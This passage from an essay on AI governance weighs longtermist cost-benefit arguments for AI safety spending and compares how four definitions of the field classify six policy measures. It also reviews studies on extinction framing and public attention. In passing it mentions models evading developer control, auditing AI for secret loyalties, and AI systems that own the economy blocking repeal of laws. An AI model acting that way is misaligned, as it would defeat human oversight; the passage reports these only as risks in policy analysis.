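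They then put together a ten-year package of measures, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

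Shulman and Thornley also assume that the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and discount it by 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that American regulators have to use. This leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the benefit, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government counts only the benefits to them.

The least certain number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous set of worlds that differ in everything people are now unsure about, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. This is a cautious intuition, and they consider 0.5 points a better estimate. They allow up to $10 billion of the package for AI safety and governance. On their conservative assumptions, this part would pay for itself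 with a much smaller reduction of about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

Someone who never thinks further ahead than their grandchildren therefore has a good reason to support much of what longtermists do in AI governance. There are other reasons to support it, such as Ord's argument in *The Precipice* that extinction would also be a failure towards past generations, who built up what people have now and passed it on.

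### How small can the reduction be?

A simpler calculation shows when the benefit to people alive today no longer justifies the spending. Suppose a programme of AI governance costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, and that each life is valued at $10 million, without discounting. The lives of 330 million Americans are then worth $3.3 quadrillion, and the programme's value is that total multiplied by the reduction in risk.

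| Reduction in the chance that everyone dies | Whose lives count | Value | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 330 million Americans alive now | $3.3 trillion | Yes |
| One in a million | 330 million Americans alive now | $3.3 billion | No |
| One in a million | The same, plus three later generations of equal size | $13.2 billion | Yes |
| One in a million | All 8 billion people alive now | $80 billion | Yes |
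| One in a billion | All 8 billion people alive now | $80 million | No |
| One in a billion | 10^14 future people | $1 trillion | Yes |

If the government counts only the benefits to Americans alive now, the programme breaks even at a risk reduction of about 1 in 330,000. A one-in-a-million reduction is too small on that basis, but also counting either the next three generations or foreigners would be enough to justify the programme. The case depends on very large numbers of future people only if the reduction is much smaller still.

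Strong longtermists can justify almost any reduction in risk this way, however small. Bostrom, as quoted by the Munich research centre global dis:connect, valued cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. Nobody can estimate effects that small. A policy expected to reduce the risk by one in a billion might just as easily increase it by the same amount, so the calculation's apparent precision means little.

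Shulman and Thornley also raise a political difficulty, that the argument "overshoots". A government that followed it consistently might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley also see a moral objection to imposing a policy on people who reject it.

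They argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures pass it anyway and further ones achieve less and less. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade of an engineered pathogen infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the chance of an outbreak, lowering the combined risk to 0.5%. An early-warning system that halved the chance of an outbreak becoming an existential catastrophe would lower the combined risk by 0.5 percentage points on its own, but by only 0.25 points if the laboratories were already safer.

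This is convincing for measures that require little sacrifice from the present generation, such as safety research. It is less convincing for AI measures that require a large sacrifice but might also have large benefits, such as halting development for decades. If a halt were the only way to avoid disaster, the two policies would differ greatly.

### Where the motive changes the advice

Longtermists would divide even a fixed budget differently. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely this century as a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Preventing nuclear war is therefore an excellent way to save lives now, but it reduces existential risk less. Shulman and Thornley expect that a strong longtermist government would move some of the money for preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics. It could still have an indirect reason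 to prevent nuclear war, since a damaged world might cope badly with the next danger.

Longtermists would also pay for refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. These would save hardly any of the people alive today, so they do badly in a normal cost-benefit analysis.

Value lock-in that kills no one is a more important case for AI governance. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* quotes one definition of value lock-in that describes AGI-based institutions that could pursue a fixed set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. If such institutions kept everyone alive and fed, the value of a statistical life would provide no reason to prevent the lock-in.

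Economists could instead ask people what they would pay to keep their political freedom. If 330 million Americans would pay $100,000 each, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of losing it would be worth $33 million. But this figure would be the same whether the regime lasted 30 years or 30,000, because it includes only the losses of people alive today. For a longtermist, the longer regime would be far worse, since it would deprive about a thousand generations of freedom instead of one.

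Shulman and Thornley propose that policy account for such concerns by counting what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. They cite a survey in which 23% of respondents considered human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

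Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade the public in this way, and otherwise to commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics. A longtermist official who kept that commitment would give much the same advice as a colleague with other motives, at least until the public's views changed.

### Delay

The motive probably matters most when governments consider slowing AI down. Bostrom has examined this question from two moral perspectives, with very different results.

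Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that a utilitarian who counts all possible future people should care far more about safety than about the speed of progress. Each year that humanity does not settle space wastes energy that could have supported vast numbers of lives. But the resources will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of them, whereas extinction loses them all. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one extra percentage point in the chance of reaching it is worth ten million years. Bostrom accordingly held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

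Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. Some 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, their yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a chance *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

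(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success extended people's remaining lives only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be a third.

This model compares launching at once with never launching, so it does not show that anyone should accept a 97% risk when they could wait for something safer. Bostrom also models waiting. With 40 years left on average, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year. If a year of safety research would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17%, launching now gives a life expectancy of 0.80 × 1,400 = 1,120 years, while waiting gives about 0.975 × 0.83 × 1,400 = 1,133, so it is better to wait. If the same year would lower the risk only from 5% to 4%, launching now gives 1,330 years and waiting about 1,310, so people alive today do better without the delay.

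A longtermist would wait in both cases, because one year is a trivial part of a future that may last millions of years. The exception would be if the extra year brought another extinction risk as large as the one it removed.

In most of Bostrom's calculations, the best delay for existing people is no more than a few years. It is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice may be never to launch. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year generally favours waiting longer, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life. But if life after superintelligence would also be much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because people would want the improvement to begin soon. Bostrom suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly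 before full deployment, but warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The two results answer different questions, so they do not show that Bostrom has abandoned his earlier view. According to the introduction to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to analyse the timing from the perspective of minimising existential risk as well, but left that for future work. He had already recognised in his 2014 book that concern for existing people favours speed, as summarised in the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the 2026 paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

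People who care mainly about their own survival may want to deploy AGI sooner than is good for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors should accept more. Spreading better safety techniques therefore might not always reduce existential risk, presumably because such actors could respond by deploying sooner. So the motives of whoever decides on deployment may matter as much as those of the people who write the rules.

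### Doubts about the expected gains

Political critics such as Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, want "longtermist abstractions" to get less attention. Several philosophers instead question whether the longtermist argument works even if future people matter as much as present ones.

One problem is cluelessness, meaning that people may have no idea whether an action will make the far future better or worse. Greaves separates two kinds of case. In the first, distant effects, such as those of a chance meeting in the street, are as likely to be good as bad, and people can reasonably ignore them. In the second, there are serious reasons to expect good effects and serious reasons to expect bad ones, so deciding what to do is much harder. For example, a new AI company with high safety standards might make the industry more careful, but it might also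 intensify the race to build powerful systems.

AI governance seems to have plenty of such cases. Muehlhauser spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement about which would do more good than harm. These people did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk.

Longtermists can respond by choosing actions that look good in many futures. Clarke recommends that most policy work build general abilities, such as governments' ability to monitor AI development, and also recommends a few specific, clearly good measures, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. Longtermists also rightly point out that a malaria programme has unknown effects on the far future too, so anyone who counts all consequences has the same problem. But this doesn't make AI governance any more predictable.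 Their point may even strengthen Shulman and Thornley's case for cost-benefit analysis, because analysts can at least roughly estimate how many lives a measure will save in the next ten years.

David Thorstad, in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), questions the size of the gain. Preventing extinction this century has enormous value only if humanity would then survive for a very long time. Suppose that each century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. People who survive this century can then expect a total value of *v* ÷ *r*, counting the present century. Reducing this century's risk by an amount *c* therefore adds

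*c* × *v* ÷ *r*.

Since *c* cannot be larger than *r*, the gain cannot exceed *v*, so even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one more century. If the risk is 20% per century, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005 centuries, or half a year. Surprisingly, people gain less from making this century safer if they expect later centuries to be more dangerous.

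Half a year of life for eight billion people is still a large benefit, and Thorstad does not deny that reducing existential risk can be worthwhile. He disputes the claim that its value is astronomical. Longtermists usually defend that claim by arguing that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall steeply. If it fell to 0.01% per century after this one, the same 0.1-point reduction would be worth ten centuries, 2,000 times as much.

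AI might cause such a fall in risk. Bostrom expects that well-aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Thorstad thinks longtermists need much stronger evidence that risk will drop so far and stay so low. The expected gains from AI governance therefore depend both on avoiding a disaster during the transition and on how safe the world becomes afterwards, which is even harder to predict.

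Discounting would remove most of these gains. At 3% a year, one life today counts as much as 19 lives a century from now, and the whole future, however long, counts only about 34 times as much as the present year. In the example of the $10 billion programme, if a new generation arrives every 30 years, including all later generations would raise the value of a one-in-a-million reduction from $3.3 billion to only $5.6 billion, so the programme would still cost more than it is worth.

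The usual reply is that the reasons for discounting money do not apply to lives. A dollar is worth more today because people can invest it, and because their descendants may be richer and need it less. Neither fact makes a later death less bad for the person who dies. In 1928, the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less merely because they are later. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that, without such discounting, the present generation would have to save an unreasonable share of its income for later ones. His objection resembles Shulman and Thornley's worry about overshooting. It may be a better argument against demanding too much of people today than for caring less about people in the future.

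Nearly everyone accepts discounting for the chance that future people will never exist. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the whole future counts for about a thousand times as much as the present year, and if the risk is one in a million, about a million times as much. So even longtermists who reject every other reason for discounting need a forecast of how dangerous the coming centuries will be.

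## Where the four definitions agree and disagree on particular cases

People who work on AI governance often use the field's names interchangeably, even though each name is based on a different criterion. The clearest example is the appendix to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which gives transformative and long-term AI governance the same definition, word for word. That definition covers governing, now or later, both long-term AI and nearer-term AI that might influence the distant future.

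The wording matches a passage by Baum and Schuett, who were defining only long-term AI governance. It works for that purpose, but it is too broad to define transformative AI governance because it does not mention the size of AI's effects. It also includes nearer-term AI only if it affects the long-term future, while "long-term AI", which for Baum and Schuett mostly means future systems such as AGI, is assumed to do so.

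Maas has also replaced "long-term" with "transformative" in a title. In July 2022 Maas published the introduction to a series on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance*. The introduction is now called *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, but its text still describes a "Long-term AI Governance community", and Maas's page for the whole series keeps the old title. A copy on GreaterWrong has "long-term" in its web address, while a forum link that Maas shared has "transformative".

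The companion review, *Advanced AI governance*, combines two more of the names, describing its subject as "advanced, potentially transformative AI systems". *The longtermist AI governance landscape* notes that longtermist work "overlaps significantly" with work on transformative AI. Treating the terms as close can mislead, because particular cases show that the four criteria often pick out substantially different work.

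### Six measures

The table below applies the criteria to six measures. The first three columns concern the AI that each measure governs:

- A measure meets the capability criterion if it deals specifically with AI that is highly capable and general, or far more capable than existing systems.
- It meets the effect criterion if that AI could bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution.
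- It meets the time-span criterion if there is an identifiable way for the AI's effects to last more than a century.

The last column is a rough judgement of how often a rule's supporters are motivated by concern for the very long-term future, since their motives can't be inferred from the rule itself.

| Measure | Capability | Effect | Time span | Longtermist motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test reporting for models above a compute threshold | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Sometimes |
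| Bias audits of hiring software | No | No | Disputed | Rarely |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | No | Disputed | Yes | Sometimes |
| Income support during rapid automation | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Rarely |
| Rules against AI-enabled permanent authoritarian rule | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Legal status for possibly conscious AI | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Sometimes |

No measure clearly meets all four criteria. Rules against permanent authoritarian rule come closest, and bias audits are furthest away.

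### Test reporting and hiring audits

California's SB 53 is a real example of test reporting. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the results, when they release a new frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It meets the capability criterion because its compute threshold is meant to single out the most capable general models. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

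The law's effect is disputed because it sets a low bar for catastrophe but covers models that may transform society. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The American economy produces $1 billion in less than 20 minutes, so damage at that threshold would be far smaller than the change brought by an industrial revolution. But developers' reports on the models they have to assess could give early warning of a change that large.

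The time span is disputed for a similar reason. AGORA's text of the law does not require permanent harm, so a cyberattack could qualify even if every victim recovered within a month. But the law also covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, and people might never be able to reverse this. It excludes gradually accumulating harm because the damage must come from one incident.

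People can support the law for many reasons. The legislature's stated reasons include hacking, biological attacks and public trust, but not future generations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy, which is useful to a government whatever its time horizon.

Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex and race within the past year. The rule applies to quite simple scoring software, so it does not meet the capability criterion. Some hiring tools are now much more sophisticated. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers use AI agents to reject applicants before a person has read their CVs.

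Hiring audits could still serve the purpose in Maas's definition of advanced AI governance by setting good precedents for transformative AI. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* describes regulating today's AI in this way as one approach, called "path-setting".

Unfair hiring can do serious harm to many people, but it does not change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is less clear whether it could have the irreversible consequences that Prunkl and Whittlestone ask about, since the bias would have to survive people's attempts to remove it.

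Audits do not always find it. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role. A simple invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose 100 black and 100 white people apply for management jobs, and the same numbers apply for jobs as cashiers:

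| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 20 | 40 |
| Cashier | 60 | 40 |
| Both together | 80 | 80 |

An auditor who combined the two jobs would find no difference, even though white applicants are twice as likely to be selected for management. If software steered one group into lower-paid work for decades, that group's children and grandchildren would probably inherit less.

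But there are many opportunities to correct such a problem. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing pressure on employers in one state. Lawmakers also change the rules quickly. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act, which covered employment decisions, in May, before the original version took effect. Biased hiring software could prolong inequality, but it is unlikely by itself to lock it in for a century.

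### Nuclear command and income support

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has called for a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* gives this as an example of longtermist policy work. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit is weaker, since AI could still process the warnings that people base the decision on.

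The software could be dangerous without being advanced. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A simple program with the authority to respond could have started a war. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* likewise points out that debates about extreme risks often do not assume that AI is general.

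A full-scale nuclear war would have effects lasting more than a century even if humanity eventually recovered, so the measure meets the time-span criterion. The definitions disagree on whether the AI itself would be transformative. The part of Karnofsky's detailed definition that covers AI-based technologies requires such a technology to be the main driver of the transition. In a nuclear war, the main driver would be the weapons, and the software would only have set them off. Dafoe's looser definition requires only that AI could lead to radical changes in welfare.

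Almost everyone wants to prevent nuclear war, not just longtermists. An official who supports the limits only to protect people alive today is doing long-term AI governance without being a longtermist.

In the 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed funding income support with an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large American companies and privately owned land. Companies would pay in shares, and every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution of money and shares.

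The capability criterion is disputed here because people who lose their income need help whether one general system or thousands of narrow ones replaced them. A scheme that starts paying when unemployment reaches a certain level would not need to distinguish between these causes. Still, it is hard to see how AI could replace most workers within a few years without being very general, so preparing for rapid automation may in practice mean preparing for advanced AI.

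The measure meets the effect criterion only because the case assumes rapid automation, which has not happened yet. Giella reports that American employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 by the end of November. That is up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025, but it is still fewer than one American job in a thousand.

How long the effects last depends on what governments do about lost incomes. A benefit that supports people for three years may have no effect on the next century. But if AI made most labour worthless, the owners of AI companies might hold nearly all the wealth, and other people could no longer pressure them by striking. Giving every citizen shares in these companies from the start might prevent that concentration of power from becoming permanent.

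Most people who favor income support want to help those who lose their jobs, but longtermists are also interested in sharing AI's profits. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* mentions the "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits. Besides reducing inequality, this could weaken companies' incentive to race each other to develop advanced AI.

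### Permanent rule and conscious AI

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, proposes rules to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. For example, AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, and auditors should check them for secret loyalties to particular people. These rules are mainly meant to prevent seizures of power, but doing so would also help to prevent permanent rule.

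Whether such rules concern advanced AI depends on how advanced AI must be to make a regime permanent. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites arguments that existing surveillance systems may be enough to contribute to "digital authoritarianism". Making a dictatorship permanent is much harder than contributing to one, because the regime would have to survive the deaths of its leaders, splits among their successors and revolts by its own army. One of the review's definitions of value lock-in accordingly assumes AGI. A ban on facial recognition in public places and a rule about AGI-controlled armies might therefore have the same purpose, but only the rule about armies would clearly be about advanced AI.

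The case meets the time-span criterion by assumption. It also meets the effect criterion under Karnofsky's detailed definition, but not under definitions based on economic growth.

Longtermists often work on this problem because they care so much about how long the regime lasts, but wanting to live in a democracy is reason enough to support the same rules.

Legal status for AI is the hardest case to classify. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Utah, by contrast, has prohibited its government from recognising AI as a legal person.

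Salib and Goldstein's proposal is clearly about advanced AI, but a law for possibly conscious AI might not be, because even a fairly simple system might be able to suffer. Consciousness is not the same as capability, so a superintelligent system might feel nothing.

The effects depend partly on how many such systems there are. Most people would never notice if a few research models had legal protection, but the economy and the law would change completely if billions of copies could own businesses and compete with people for land and energy. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* quotes a warning that giving AI too many or too few rights could be a catastrophe on the scale of a world war. On this view, refusing legal status would not avoid the risk.

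The law's effects might last, even though legislatures can normally repeal laws, because AI systems that owned much of the economy could perhaps prevent repeal. If people instead denied any status to conscious AI and came to depend on its labour, they might find it very hard to stop exploiting it, as happened with slavery. Both outcomes are speculative, and nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in AI.

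Even people who support legal rights for AI have different motives. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems with property and contracts would have something to lose from a conflict with humans, so rights would make humans safer. Others care about the welfare of the AI systems. Concern for the very long-term future might also motivate either group, but it isn't required for either position.

### Which fields contain which

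The cases show that long-term work need not be longtermist. Longtermist work is usually long-term, however, because people motivated by AI's very long-term effects normally choose work they believe could influence those effects. If they misjudge this and work on a rule that turns out to have no bearing on the distant future, their work has a longtermist motive but does not meet the time-span criterion for long-term AI governance.

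Advanced AI and transformative AI overlap, but neither category contains the other. Suppose a company trains an extraordinarily capable model, decides it is too dangerous and locks it away. The model is advanced but does not transform anything. Under many definitions it would still count as transformative because of what it *could* do, so the example distinguishes the two categories mainly under definitions that require a change to have happened.

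A company might also keep its best model from the public while employees use it to do research or design its successor. According to AGORA's text of California's law, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. A rule that applied only to products on the market would not cover these models, even if they were the most capable in the world.

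Simpler AI can be transformative without being advanced. AI for interpreting surveillance data, Karnofsky's example, needs only to be cheap and widely used.

Almost all transformative AI is also long-term AI. Few people can imagine the effects of the industrial revolution fading away, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition requires practically irreversible change. Definitions based on growth, however, can be met by a temporary boom. AI could make the economy grow ten times as fast for five years, and a war or an energy shortage might then return it to its old path. Such a boom would probably have some permanent effects, although the definition doesn't require them.

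Long-term AI need not be transformative, because narrow systems can have lasting effects on a small scale. Suppose a program that helps fishing fleets find their catch drives a species of fish to extinction. The loss is permanent, but the economy changes little. The duplicated definition in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* is therefore a poor fit for transformative AI governance, because it would include rules for the fishing program, however little the program affected society.

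### Why the differences can seem unimportant

The four fields nearly coincide for people who assume that general AI will arrive soon, that its effects will be very large, and that there is a real chance it will do permanent harm.

If general AI is only a few years away, preparing for it and regulating the strongest current models are almost the same job. If its effects will be very large, it will also be transformative. If it might do permanent harm, it is an obvious priority for longtermists and for anyone else who studies the long-term future. Many people with other motives would work on it too, since the worst outcomes would also kill or oppress people alive today.

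These assumptions are common in the field but not universal. Winter and Bullock assume only that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* includes a "skeptical" perspective, whose supporters may think that transformative AI is impossible, that long-term effects should not take priority, or that nobody can reliably shape the future. Longtermists also disagree about the risks. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier on how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe.

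Suppose first that general AI is 80 years away. Rules for the most capable models would still apply to the best models of the time, but those might not be very capable in absolute terms. Governments could still face transformative effects from widely used narrow systems, such as surveillance software. Many longtermists would probably leave the field. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* suggests that longtermists should give AI governance a lower priority if transformative AI is very far off, and some might work on preventing pandemics instead. Audits of AI hiring tools and limits on AI in nuclear command would matter just as much, but fewer of the people working on them would be longtermists.

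Suppose that general AI arrives soon but has only modest effects, because most organisations hardly use it. Advanced AI governance would still matter, since governments could require developers to test the AI. There would be little need for large-scale income support, and transformative AI governance would have much less to address. Longtermists might still be concerned, because even without widespread adoption, one group could cause a permanent catastrophe by using AI to design an extremely deadly pathogen.

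Finally, suppose that general AI arrives soon and transforms the economy, but people can recover from any harm it does. Advanced and transformative AI governance would still cover mostly the same work, and income support would be one of their main concerns. That work would also be long-term, because it would affect the next century, as the industrial revolution did. But longtermists would have much less reason to do it. If humanity recovered from even the worst mistake within 100 years, the damage would affect only one ten-thousandth of a million-year future, although it could last for the whole lifetime of anyone born just after the mistake.

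## What studies show about divided communities and the effects of framing

Some critics' main objection to longtermists' work is that talk of human extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Some researchers have tested parts of this claim, and others have counted how often people in AI safety write papers with people in AI ethics, a field that mostly studies present harms.

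### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as an existential risk, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

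In February 2024, participants rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in May and asked all three questions in June.

The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the study's many hypotheses.

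| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
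| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Five of the six ratings of immediate harms also rose, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The May rating for impact fell, but the drop narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level after the adjustment. The June experiment, which had more participants, did not find the same drop. In June, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

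The paper's title slightly overstates its results, since one of them did lean towards distraction. The experiments also measured people's answers right after they read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Separate ratings let people become more worried about everything at once, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose where to send them. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

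*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators as an open question.

### Effects on governments and funders

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that talk of extinction changed what policymakers paid attention to. Kayser-Bril notes that neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. But in September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of an open letter about extinction, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed.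 Kayser-Bril concludes that the companies benefited by making present risks seem smaller.

This sequence shows that officials took up a new subject, but not that they neglected the old one because of it. ChatGPT also appeared between the earlier documents and the speech, and would have changed the discussion anyway. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people by increasing hype and investment. It suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made people more worried about existential risk. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

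Governments' decisions in late 2023 offer mixed evidence on whether attention to existential risk draws attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, even though it came five months after leading researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction risk. But at the Bletchley summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

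Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy, which started its AI risk programme in 2016, had given $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023. The chapter is a narrative history, not a dataset of grants. The total includes technical research, conferences and training, so it does not show how much went to governance or to longtermists working on it.

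Grants for work on present harms continued after extinction became a prominent subject. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years. These grants might have been larger if fewer people had talked about extinction, but there is no way to observe that.

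Totals are also a poor measure of what the money achieved. Campos and Schiff describe a dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant sped up AI development and so increased the risk. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's safety work.

### Which words appeal to the public

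People who want stricter AI rules have reason to doubt that extinction is a good subject for campaigns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of an AI takeover. These explanations come from earlier psychological research, and comparing messages does not show which is right. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they looked for messages that work. They recommend campaigning on everyday concerns partly because this could also create political demand for measures against the most severe risks.

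If that is right, extinction interests voters too little to displace their other worries, contrary to the usual distraction argument. Concern about present harms may even help governments act on extreme risks. Officials could still react differently, because they meet researchers and company executives whom most voters never hear from.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran surveys and experiments on how the public responds to different names for effective altruism, longtermism and related causes. "Longtermism" was consistently less popular than the alternatives, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" was relatively popular. People generally preferred specific causes, such as AI safety and preparing for pandemics, to broad ideas. These findings are useful for writing to the public, but a ministry choosing an adviser may care much more about expertise than about a label.

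Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records a grant of $88,240 for experiments on branding within the effective altruism and longtermism movements. The funder used "longtermism" to describe the research but not in the name of the programme that made the grant, "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

### Two organisations that changed their names

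Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said it changed its name mainly because it was working more with other donors. "Co" suggests collaboration, and a coefficient multiplies whatever follows it. Neither the old name nor the organization's general mission, which was to help others as much as it could with the resources it had, included the word "longtermist", so the word's absence from the new name is not evidence of a change of view.

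The Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law and AI, is a clearer case of changed wording. Its 2021 research agenda ranked legal questions on longtermist grounds and covered synthetic biology as well as AI. The institute now describes itself as a think tank working on the legal challenges of AI, which explains what the staff study but not why. They may have changed their moral views, or they may hold the same views and see no need to mention them. Narrowing its work to AI would also give the institute a good reason to put AI in its name, whatever its staff believe about future generations.

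### How researchers and policy documents define AI

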